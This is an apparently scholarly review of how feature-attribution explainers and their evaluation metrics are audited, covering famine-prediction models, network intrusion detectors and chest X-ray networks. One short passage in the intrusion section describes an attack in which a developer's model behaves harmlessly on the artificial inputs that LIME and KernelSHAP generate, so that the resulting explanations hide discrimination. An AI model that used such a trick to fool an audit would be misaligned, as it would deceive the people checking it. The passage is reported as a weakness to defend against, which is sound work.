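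The corrected order isn't a reliable ranking either, because ablation scores depend on the model as well as the explainer. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models. One spreads its weight over four features (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), and the other puts 0.7 on a single feature. Even with exact attributions for both, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The highest attainable score also varied between real language models, averaging about 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another. They propose finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could achieve on a given model and input, then reporting where the explainer's score falls between them. This changed the ranking of models considerably but mostly preserved the ranking of explainers within each model.

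Comparisons within one model are therefore safer. In the Madagascar audit, SHAP and LIME were almost equally good at finding features that moved XGBoost's output, and SHAP was slightly better on the forest. They differed clearly only on the neural network, where replacing SHAP's top three features changed the output by an average of 16%, while replacing LIME's changed it by 1.6%. The Trust Score still ranks LIME higher on that network.

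### Falling curves and random rankings

| Model and explainer | F₃ | F₅ | F₁₀ | F₄₁ | F₈₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
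| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

Ralinirina and colleagues take a falling curve as evidence that the explainer has ranked the features correctly. The neural network with LIME has the steepest fall, so they conclude that its top three features are important. But most of that fall comes between the 10th and the 41st feature, and LIME's ten highest-ranked features together changed the output by only about 4%.

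A random ranking would usually produce a falling curve too, because replacing more features tends to move the output further. The ranking hardly affects the end of the curve, because only one original value remains after the auditor has replaced 82 of the 83 features. SHAP and LIME therefore have the same F₈₂ on each model to within 0.001, and this value makes up a fifth of the mean.

XGBoost's flat curve has at least two possible causes. Ralinirina and colleagues believe that the model's output shifts by a constant fraction regardless of which features they remove. However, they only removed features that an explainer had ranked highly. XGBoost may instead rely on three features or fewer, and both explainers may have found them, in which case the flat curve is a sign of excellent explanations. Removing features in random order would distinguish the two causes. If the model relied on a single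 feature, three features chosen at random from 83 would include it only 3.6% of the time, so the random curve would start near 1. If removing any three features had the same effect, the random curve would be flat at 0.62.

Other researchers include this baseline. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, explained grocery sales forecasts for 30 products in particular stores, the same number of cases as in the Madagascar audit. Removing parts of the input in order of attribution changed the forecasts more than removing them in random order. The gap averaged 0.217 (p ≈ 0.00003) with a standard deviation of 0.24, so Kechyn claims faithfulness for the set of forecasts as a whole and not for each one. *TabSHAP* (2026) makes a similar comparison on tabular data.

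An auditor would also have to vary the replacement values, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explainers in such tests depends heavily on them. Averages are a questionable choice for the Madagascar data, which include categories encoded as numbers, because the average of several codes may not correspond to any category.

### Overconfident models

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat curve to overconfidence. They warn that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing even important features barely changes them, so every F_k approaches 1 and the metric can't separate good explanations from bad ones. The warning is sound, but it doesn't apply to XGBoost, which had the lowest F of the three models and whose output changed by 38% after the first three replacements.

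*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows how the problem arises in its audit of language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. Suppose such a model sorts emergency patients, and a patient's notes contain two warning signs that would each justify immediate care. Removing one might lower the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability would only fall from 0.989 to 0.943, and the Madagascar formula would give F = 0.95. If the log-odds had fallen by the same 1.7 from 0.85 to −0.85, the probability would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.30 and F would be 0.43. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the score depends on how sure the model was to begin with.

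Delaunay measures the drop in log-odds as well as in probability, and computes SHAP values on the log-odds scale. To compare the two scales, Delaunay planted rules in the instructions, such as that a note is urgent if it contains either of two code words. SHAP recovered the interaction between the words in 89% to 100% of cases on log-odds, compared with 57% to 82% on probabilities. For rules that required both words, the two scales did about equally well.

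The Madagascar audit may have mixed log-odds and probabilities. TreeSHAP explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default, according to the SHAP documentation. If Ralinirina and colleagues kept that setting and calculated F from probabilities, they tested explanations of the log-odds against probabilities.

They recommend regularising or calibrating a model before auditing its explanations. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that calibrating on intact records isn't enough. They tested two kinds of neural network on four tabular datasets, replacing features with averages as in the Madagascar audit. Ordinary calibration made the largest calibration error worse in seven of the eight combinations. A version that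 varies the correction with the number of replaced features reduced that error in all eight. It required 200 validation records for each dataset, almost as many as the Madagascar models had for training.

### Empty and random explanations that count as stable

The empty explanations also affected R. A set of zeros can't be rescaled to sum to 1, so the divergence was undefined. Ralinirina and colleagues solved this by adding 0.0000000001 to every attribution. After rescaling, each of the 83 features in an empty explanation has a share of 1/83. If the explanations of the noisy copies are also empty, all the shares are identical, so the divergence is 0 and R is 1, the highest possible stability score.

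The researchers say that their framework detects when explanations become uninformative. But the failed calculation revealed the problem, and the added constant then hid it from the score. XGBoost with SHAP has the highest R in the study, 0.978, but readers can't tell from the paper how much of this comes from empty explanations, which would have been easy to count separately.

R can also be high for noise. If an explainer ignored the model and drew 83 new random numbers from a normal distribution every time, and the auditor used their absolute values, the expected R would be about 0.80 with base-2 logarithms and higher with natural ones. LIME scored between 0.66 and 0.74 on the three original models. The random explainer scores high because it spreads its attributions over all 83 features, so any two of its explanations overlap substantially, whereas explanations that concentrate on a few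 features can diverge much more.

Other stability metrics have a similar weakness. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested average and maximum sensitivity in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*. Both metrics correctly gave perfect scores to the exact explanations of a decision tree, but neither identified purely random explanations as faulty.

The comparison between SHAP and LIME is more useful. On the forest, R was 0.902 for SHAP and 0.700 for LIME, and the same noisy records would have been a fair test of both. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest that TreeSHAP did better because it calculates its values exactly, while LIME uses random samples. On the neural network, where SHAP also had to use sampling, the two methods had similar scores. Part of LIME's instability may therefore come from the random seed rather than the noise in the record, and explaining an unchanged record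 several times would show how much. The researchers also acknowledge that random noise doesn't represent real variation well, since a drought doesn't resemble a random change in rainfall.

### One number and its weights

Ralinirina and colleagues see an advantage in computing both metrics on the same data and model, because the resulting figure is directly comparable across pairs of model and explainer. They don't claim that the metrics themselves are new. They admit that one number loses detail, but argue that adjustable weights make the trade-off explicit. An auditor might give stability more than half the weight for explanations shown to non-technical field staff, while a regulator who needs explanations to reflect the model accurately might give more weight to fidelity.

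In the published figures, the forest with SHAP ranks first when the weights are equal. If stability has more than about 70% of the weight, XGBoost with SHAP ranks first, so field staff would get the explainer that sometimes returned nothing. If fidelity has more than about 65%, the neural network with LIME ranks first, and the regulator would get the explanations whose top three features changed the output by 1.6%. Explicit weights are better than hidden ones, but they can't correct a component that measures the wrong thing. The researchers say no setting is right for every case.

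Averaging can hide a failure even when the component scores are sound. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) tested saliency maps for models on very small devices. Reducing the maps from size 10 to size 1 raised their stability from 0.82 to a perfect 1 but lowered their fidelity from 0.94 to 0.05. An equally weighted average of the two scores would still give the reduced maps 0.53.

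Some composite scores limit this kind of compensation. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, caps the total at 30 out of 100 if any of three critical scores is below 30. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) takes the lower of two certificates, one for predictions and one for explanations. Using the lower of R and F in the Madagascar audit would move XGBoost with SHAP from third place to last, just behind XGBoost with LIME.

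The subtitle of Ralinirina and colleagues' paper promises "trust certification", and in an abstract for a conference in February 2026 they wrote that the framework successfully flags models that rely on spurious correlations. The full paper doesn't describe a test of this. It reports that rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices consistently rank among the top three features. These are plausible causes of hunger, but neither R nor F measures whether a model uses them for good reasons. The researchers also caution that the results may not transfer to other data. An audit profile, which reports each metric separately, would at least have shown XGBoost's stability of 0.978 alongside its fidelity of 0.620 and a count of its empty explanations.

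## A six-part audit of network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector reads a summary of each connection, such as its protocol, duration and packet sizes, and classifies the connection as normal traffic or a type of attack. Explanations can help security analysts decide which alerts to investigate. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) audits such explanations and reports six separate results instead of combining them into one number like the Trust Score. It also finds that explainers often query a detector about connections that could not exist, which is a problem for both explanations and metrics.

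### Impossible connections

LIME, SHAP and ablation tests all change some features of an input and leave the others unchanged. But in network data, features constrain each other. El-Mahmoud and colleagues sort these constraints into four families.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | A connection's duration is never negative. |
| Order | The longest packet is at least as long as the average one, which is at least as long as the shortest. |
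| Gate | A connection that doesn't use TCP has no TCP flags. |
| Derived | The range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum. |

TCP and UDP are the two main protocols for carrying data across the internet. TCP uses flags to open and close a connection, and UDP has none. If an explainer combines the protocol of a UDP record with the flags of a TCP record, the resulting record breaks a gate rule. Training does not prepare the detector for such a record, but the detector's output on it still affects the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this domain blindness.

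Researchers had noticed the problem before. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) used synthetic data with known correct explanations. Splicing features from different records created artificial outliers, and the explanations of an outlier detector were wrong. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a version of SHAP that queries the model only in the region where real data lie. They also warned that earlier methods for avoiding unrealistic inputs depend too much on the data distribution and can mislead. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use explicit rules instead of an estimated region.

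Dishonest developers can exploit these queries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any model by sampling combinations of features. The attacker's model discriminates on real records but gives harmless outputs on the unrealistic ones that the two methods generate, so the explanations look harmless.

### The invariance theorem

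El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explainer can avoid this weakness by querying the detector only with records that obey the rules. If two detectors respond identically to every such query, the explainer gives both the same explanation.

If the explainer runs on both detectors with the same record and the same random numbers, its first query is the same for both, since it has received no outputs yet. That query obeys the rules, so the outputs match. The explainer chooses its next query from the outputs it has received so far, so the second query is also the same, and so on until it stops. It then computes both explanations from identical information, so they match too.

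Conversely, if the explainer makes a single rule-breaking query and the response affects the result, changing that response can change the explanation even when the responses to all permitted queries stay the same.

A small example shows what an auditor gains from the theorem and what the auditor gives up. One detector uses the stored range of packet lengths as its score. Another calculates its score by subtracting the minimum length from the maximum, without using the stored range, so the two detectors give the same score to every possible connection. The connection to explain has packets of 100 to 1,500 bytes, and a normal connection used for comparison has packets of 200 to 600 bytes. Both detectors score the first at 1,400 and the second at 400, a difference of 1,000.

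| Explainer and detector | Maximum | Minimum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP, detector using the stored range | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary SHAP, detector using maximum − minimum | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| SHAP with the range recomputed in every query, either detector | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The last row follows because SHAP averages over the orders in which fields are revealed. Revealing the maximum first raises the score from 400 to 1,300, and revealing it second raises it from 500 to 1,400, a gain of 900 either way. Revealing the range changes nothing, because the explainer overwrites that field. The two detectors therefore get the same explanation, as the theorem requires, but the range gets no attribution even for the detector that uses only the range. This may not matter to an analyst who wants to understand a suspicious connection, but it would direct a developer looking for a corrupted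 input field to the wrong one.

The theorem also requires more than matching scores if the explainer uses gradients. For example, one detector may ignore a feature v while another adds v to its score. If the rules fix v at zero, the two always give the same score, but their gradients differ.

For explainers that choose queries at random, El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the explainer uses the same random numbers for both detectors, the chance that the two explanations differ is at most the chance that a run includes a rule-breaking query, calculated for whichever detector has the lower chance. This bound is of little use when a run has many queries. If one query in 1,000 breaks a rule, independently of the others, a run of 5,000 queries has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

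Invariance doesn't make an explanation correct, either, since an explainer that ignored the detector's outputs altogether would also be invariant.

### Four modified explainers

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built "protocol-aware" versions of four explainers. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation for the input with its activation for a baseline, then passes the differences back through the network to the features.

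- LIME draws a protocol from the training data, samples the other discrete features from records with that protocol, and adds noise to the continuous features. A repair routine then corrects any broken rules before LIME queries the detector.
- SHAP fills in hidden features from normal traffic. KernelSHAP also repairs each combined record, but the faster versions for trees and neural networks do not.
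- Integrated Gradients uses the training record closest to the decision threshold as its baseline, instead of a row of zeros. It changes the continuous features gradually and then switches the discrete ones, such as the protocol, in separate steps.
- DeepLIFT uses the same new baseline and is otherwise unchanged.

Only LIME and KernelSHAP pass their altered records through the repair routine, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the other versions. Integrated Gradients, for instance, can still break a gate rule. If the baseline is a UDP record and the explained record uses TCP, the protocol stays UDP while the continuous features change, so any continuous measure of TCP flags rises above zero on a UDP connection. Choosing a baseline with the same protocol would prevent this, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that as an optional extension.

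The audit also didn't measure how often the standard explainers break rules or how often the modified ones still do, and it didn't test the changes to sampling, baselines and repair separately. It can therefore show that the modified explainers give different results, but not that impossible connections caused the difference.

A record might obey every declared rule and still describe traffic that no real program would send. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two further standards, whether the record resembles observed traffic and whether it could be reconstructed from actual packets, but they tested neither.

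### Six results kept apart

The audit used four public datasets and three types of detector: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. The six results are:

- *Faithfulness*, which the paper calls model alignment. The auditor sets the top-ranked features to their averages and correlates the sizes of their attributions with the fall in the score of the true class.
- *Repeatability*, the Jaccard overlap of the top features when the explainer runs again on the same record.
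- *Stability after an attack and repair*. An attacker alters a record to make the detector misclassify it, and the repair routine corrects any broken rules. The auditor then compares the explanations before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions.
- *Agreement* between different combinations of detector and explainer.
- *Usefulness for feature reduction*, measured by how many features a developer can drop, using the explainer's ranking, and how much accuracy new detectors then lose.
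- *Cost*, the computing time per explanation.

The table gives the neural network's results, except for agreement, which is measured between pairs. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Repeatability | Similarity after attack | Features dropped | Change in F1 (points) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, standard | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 86.5% | −1.88 | 65.1 |
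| SHAP, protocol-aware | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 85.3% | −0.68 | 828.8 |
| LIME, standard | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 59.1% | −1.15 | 92.2 |
| LIME, protocol-aware | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 84.3% | −4.27 | 1,690.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 88.5% | −2.25 | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, protocol-aware | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 90.5% | −0.89 | 54.6 |
| DeepLIFT, standard | 0.51 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 84.5% | −2.25 | 0.01 |
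| DeepLIFT, protocol-aware | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 89.6% | −0.94 | 6.7 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues made this audit profile "noncompensatory", so that a good result in one column can't make up for a bad one in another. They argue that each column concerns a separate condition for relying on an explanation. Standard DeepLIFT was perfectly repeatable, but after an attack its explanations bore almost no relation to the originals. Getting the same explanation from a second run doesn't help an analyst in that situation.

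Reporting several metrics for intrusion detectors isn't new. According to *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), an earlier evaluation called E-XAI used six, including stability and efficiency, on three datasets. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared explainers on 2,000 alerts with a different kind of neural network. DeepLIFT beat SHAP on all five metrics in that study's pairwise comparison, including faithfulness. SHAP has higher faithfulness in the table above, so neither audit supports a general ranking.

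SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were perfectly repeatable, which shows only that their calculations involved no randomness once the settings were fixed. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that researchers should limit claims of stability to the explainer they tested. In this audit, the same neural network had a repeatability of 1.00 with SHAP and 0.46 with protocol-aware LIME.

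### LIME's changed results

LIME changed the most. Each cell below gives the standard result followed by the protocol-aware one.

| Result and dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| Repeatability, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Repeatability, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
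| Repeatability, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |
| Faithfulness, NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
| Faithfulness, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Faithfulness, UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

In the six settings where standard LIME had perfect repeatability, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues present this drop as a main finding and conclude that repeatability depends on how LIME chooses its altered records. In the other six settings, average repeatability rose from 0.31 to 0.58, so the protocol-aware version was about equally repeatable in both groups.

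Perfect repeatability is odd for an explainer that samples at random. It occurred for all three detectors on the same two datasets, which suggests a cause in the data or the settings. A few dominant features or a fixed random seed could produce it. The paper doesn't give the seeds, the number of repeats or the number of top features compared. If the seed was fixed, network rules explain little of the fall from 1.00.

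Faithfulness changed sign in 5 of the 12 settings, including all four with the neural network. El-Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the choice of queries changes which explainer one would select using the metric. But when the neural network's results are averaged over the datasets, SHAP stayed first and LIME last, while DeepLIFT moved ahead of Integrated Gradients into second place.

The negative scores don't prove that protocol-aware LIME is unfaithful, because the metric can itself create impossible connections. Suppose a connection's shortest packet has 600 bytes and the auditor sets its longest to the dataset's average of 400. The metric then records how the detector responds to a connection whose longest packet is shorter than its shortest, a response that protocol-aware LIME is designed to ignore. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to metrics and acknowledge that averages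 can break the rules, but still used averages for this test.

The metric also compares the absolute values of attributions with signed changes. In the loan example, the attribution (+10, −8, +2) exactly matches the effect of ablating each feature, but the absolute values 10, 8 and 2 correlate at only 0.18 with the changes +10, −8 and +2. For another applicant, with exact attributions of +2, −8 and +1, the correlation is −0.98. An exact explanation can therefore get a strongly negative score when the most important feature counts against the class.

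Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such choices are part of how a metric defines faithfulness. They describe a metric by the inputs it compares, the rule for judging the model's responses, and how it combines those judgements. They prove that three common metrics can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, and they argue that an auditor must justify each choice by the purpose of the explanation. For example, an auditor whose analysts investigate only real connections would have good reason to compare only inputs that could occur as real connections.

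### Attacks, feature reduction and cost

The new baseline made Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT much more stable after an attack, while the protocol-aware versions of SHAP and LIME did slightly worse than the standard ones. These results are averages over five attack strengths. Higher similarity between explanations isn't always better, because a faithful explanation will often have to change when the prediction does. At a medium strength, the neural network still misclassified 51.5% of the records it had originally classified correctly, even after the repair. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* avoids this problem by accepting only altered records that keep the predicted class and change the confidence in an attack by no more than 0.05.

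The feature-reduction test ranks features by average attribution, drops them until a simple random forest loses more than 0.01 in F1, and then trains four new detectors on the rest. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients did well, dropping 90.5% of the features for a loss of 0.89 points. However, a chi-squared test, which ranks features by their statistical relationship with the labels and never uses the detector, dropped 80.6% for a loss of 0.87 points. The feature-reduction test therefore mainly measures how well the top-ranked features identify attacks, and a faithful explainer would score badly if the detector relied on poor features.

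Protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so explaining 10,000 alerts would take 4.7 hours. Protocol-aware DeepLIFT would need 67 seconds for the same alerts. The paper doesn't specify the hardware, so the times are comparable only with each other.

### When agreement counts as evidence

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement among 12 combinations of detector and explainer, or 66 pairs per dataset. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.256 to 0.309 across datasets, and the average overlap of the top five features ranged from 0.168 to 0.322. Agreement was low but above chance. The feature-reduction figures imply roughly 100 features per dataset, so two random lists of five would overlap by about 0.05 at most.

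The average reflects differences between detectors as well as between explainers, because many pairs differ in both, and even equally accurate models can base a prediction on different features. In one pair on NSL-KDD, LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network, and the rank correlation between them was −0.137.

Agreement averaged 0.366 among the protocol-aware combinations and 0.217 among the standard ones. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed most closely, with correlations above 0.91 on two datasets and 0.971 on a third. But both methods explained the same network and used the baseline closest to the decision threshold, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat their agreement as coherence, not as an independent check of correctness.

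*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the two methods become equivalent in certain simple networks as the difference between input and baseline shrinks. With a single neuron, they can match exactly. For example, if a detector's output is max(0, 2a + b − 2), it rises from 0 at a baseline of a = 0 and b = 0 to 3 for a record with a = 2 and b = 1.

DeepLIFT divides the rise in output, 3, by the rise in the neuron's input, 5, and multiplies each feature's weighted change by the result. This gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for a and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for b. The neuron is active for the last 60% of the path used by Integrated Gradients, so that method also gives 2.4 and 0.6. With a baseline of 1 for both features, both methods instead give 2 to a and nothing to b. Because the methods agree exactly under each baseline, their agreement doesn't help an auditor decide which baseline to use.

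Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give a philosophical argument for relying on agreement between methods. They start from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods are prone to different errors but give the same result, that result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

Agreement between two explainers is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each names the most important of ten features and is right 70% of the time, and when wrong picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both make the same mistake 1% of the time, so a feature they agree on is correct 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and the feature is correct only 70% of the time.

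Schuster and Boge add two requirements. Each explainer must first be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. The explainers must also stop agreeing when the model or the prediction is substantially different, since agreement that persists despite such differences is spurious. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness even when both requirements are met, and they say the tolerances depend on the context.

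They suggest SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as methods that seem prone to different errors. For network data, LIME and KernelSHAP are less independent than they look. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, though it weights them differently. Both methods also run the detector on connections that could not occur.

*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the pattern is correct. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The tool also displays decision rules as a separate source of information. On a German credit dataset, all three attribution methods agreed about the effect of other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.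 *XALIGN* recommends caution about that feature, which comparing the attribution methods alone would not have suggested.

Disagreement between explainers is harder to interpret than agreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it is informative about the model only if the explainers share a baseline, a path, a method of altering inputs and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise they may be measuring different things. Before reporting a disagreement, an auditor should check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare their baselines and treatment of absent features, and measure their sampling errors. Most of the 66 pairs in the intrusion audit differ in at least one of these respects, so their low average agreement is weak evidence against any single explainer.

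A comparison with expert knowledge is more independent, but it measures plausibility. El-Mahmoud and colleagues had a list of six to eight relevant features for each type of attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and they checked how many appeared among an explainer's top 15. DeepLIFT did best on botnets, finding 59% of the listed features, and protocol-aware SHAP did best on password guessing over SSH, a remote login service, finding 63%. Protocol-aware LIME averaged 6% over all attacks, while a random ranking of 100 features would find about 15%.

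### Setting a pass mark

El-Mahmoud and colleagues require "adequate evidence" on every result relevant to the intended use, but they set no pass marks. A reader still has to decide whether a faithfulness of 0.43 is adequate, and could therefore let strong results in the profile compensate for weak ones. Margins of error can't be calculated because the run-level records are missing, so a result slightly above a pass mark could be due to chance. No analysts took part, so the study doesn't show how high a score has to be before the explanations improve analysts' decisions.

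A pass mark can be based on how the explanations will be used. If an analyst reads the top five features and needs at least four of them to stay the same when LIME runs again, the pass mark is an overlap of 0.67, because the two lists must share at least four of the six features that appear in either. If the audit compared lists of five, protocol-aware LIME would pass on all four datasets with the random forest and on none with the other two detectors.

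In the 2026 preprint *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, Alshanti measures three properties of feature-importance rankings: stability across training runs, sensitivity to altered data, and agreement between logistic regression and a random forest. Alshanti sets each pass mark at a quantile of the observed scores, such as the median. An explanation must reach all three marks, so this method is noncompensatory too.

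But a pass then means only that an explanation did better than some of the others. If the pass mark for repeatability were the median of the 12 protocol-aware LIME results, the six highest would pass, including two with XGBoost at 0.60 and 0.62. If every result were half as high, the median would also halve and the same six would pass. If all 12 were excellent but slightly different, six would still fail. Quantiles can help an auditor choose the best of several candidates, but they can't show whether any of them is good enough.

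In the preprint, Alshanti provides evidence that the combined test selects better runs. Alshanti repeats the check on two new splits of a small wine dataset, using the same pass marks as in the main experiment.

| Split | Errors before selection | Runs accepted | Errors among accepted runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18 of 40 (45%) | 7 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 35.4% |
| C | 14 of 40 (35%) | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 1.2% to 29.8% |

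Choosing seven runs at random from split B would have avoided all 18 errors less than 1% of the time, so the selection probably wasn't luck, although the runs share data and aren't fully independent. The test also rejected many error-free runs, 15 of 22 in split B and 12 of 26 in split C. The true error rate among accepted runs could be as high as about one in three, the upper end of the first interval.

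An audit that counts agreement between models as a criterion can favour a mistake the models share. On one of Alshanti's synthetic datasets with a planted spurious cue, the two models' top five features overlapped completely. On real breast cancer data, where both models had an AUC above 0.99, the overlap was 0.17. An auditor who set the pass mark at a quantile of these scores would accept the rankings from the dataset with the planted cue before those from the real data.

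## Medical scans and rankings that change with the metric

A hospital could skip much of an explanation audit if the rankings in published audits also held for its own model. Medical imaging researchers have published many such rankings, mostly of explainers and sometimes of networks. Four 2026 studies, on chest X-rays, head and neck cancer, breast MRI and brain MRI, give some idea of how well these rankings carry over.

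### Chest X-rays at two stages of training

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, trained only the final layer for ten rounds, then trained the deeper layers as well for another ten. By round 19, all three networks had an AUC of at least 0.995.

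The researchers compared each network's saliency maps from round 8 with those from round 19. They kept only the X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, 2,430 of 3,354, so that no map could change because the network had corrected a mistake. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked the area above 0.2, and computed

overlap = area marked in both maps / area marked in either map

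Both of the study's explainers derive from Grad-CAM, which gives each grid of filter responses a single weight. Grad-CAM++ calculates that weight from higher-order derivatives, while LayerCAM weights each cell of a grid separately by the gradient at that cell. The table also gives a second metric from the study, the correlation between the two complete maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
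|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the network and explainer together, not of the network alone. They compare an unqualified claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test.

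The choice of metric matters even more than the choice of explainer. With either explainer, switching from overlap to correlation reverses the ranking of the three networks, moving ResNet50V2 from last to first. Elangovan and Ting treat overlap as their main metric and call ResNet50V2 unstable, mentioning its higher correlations only in an appendix.

The two metrics can diverge. Suppose a map of five patches changes from (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1, 0). The same four patches are above 0.2 both times, so the overlap is a perfect 1. But the peak has moved from the first patch to the fourth, and the correlation is only 0.11. The correlation better matches what a radiologist who looks at the brightest spot would see.

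### One class with half the weight

The overlaps in the table are weighted averages in which Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, therefore has 53% of the total weight. InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM depends entirely on that class, where its overlap is 0.775 and DenseNet201's is 0.617. After weighting, this difference adds 0.083 to InceptionV3's lead, more than the whole lead of 0.078.

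The results for separate classes also fall short of a full reversal. Switching explainers changes which of these two networks leads in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. In the paper's significance tests, which appear to count every X-ray equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, while DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ grows to 0.127. The explainer still matters a great deal for some diseases. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly differs (0.825 and 0.818).

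The weights can even change which network a developer should choose. Elangovan and Ting propose scoring each network by its average overlap across explainers minus the variance between them. Their appendix gives DenseNet201 0.736 and InceptionV3 0.675, which match the scores from weighting every X-ray equally. The weighted overlaps in the table would give DenseNet201 0.69 and InceptionV3 0.71, putting InceptionV3 ahead.

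It's also unclear whether the maps should have stayed the same. The second stage of training changed what the networks compute, and InceptionV3's F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two checkpoints. In the parameter test, an auditor would count unchanged maps as a failure. Low overlap could mean that the network learned to use better evidence.

### Objections to testing several explainers

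A developer might argue that one explainer is enough if it suits the network and the task. Elangovan and Ting answer that there is no agreed way to match explainers to networks, and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging largely by convention. Allowing developers to report only one explainer also makes selective reporting easier, since a developer could publish InceptionV3's 0.777 and leave out its 0.643.

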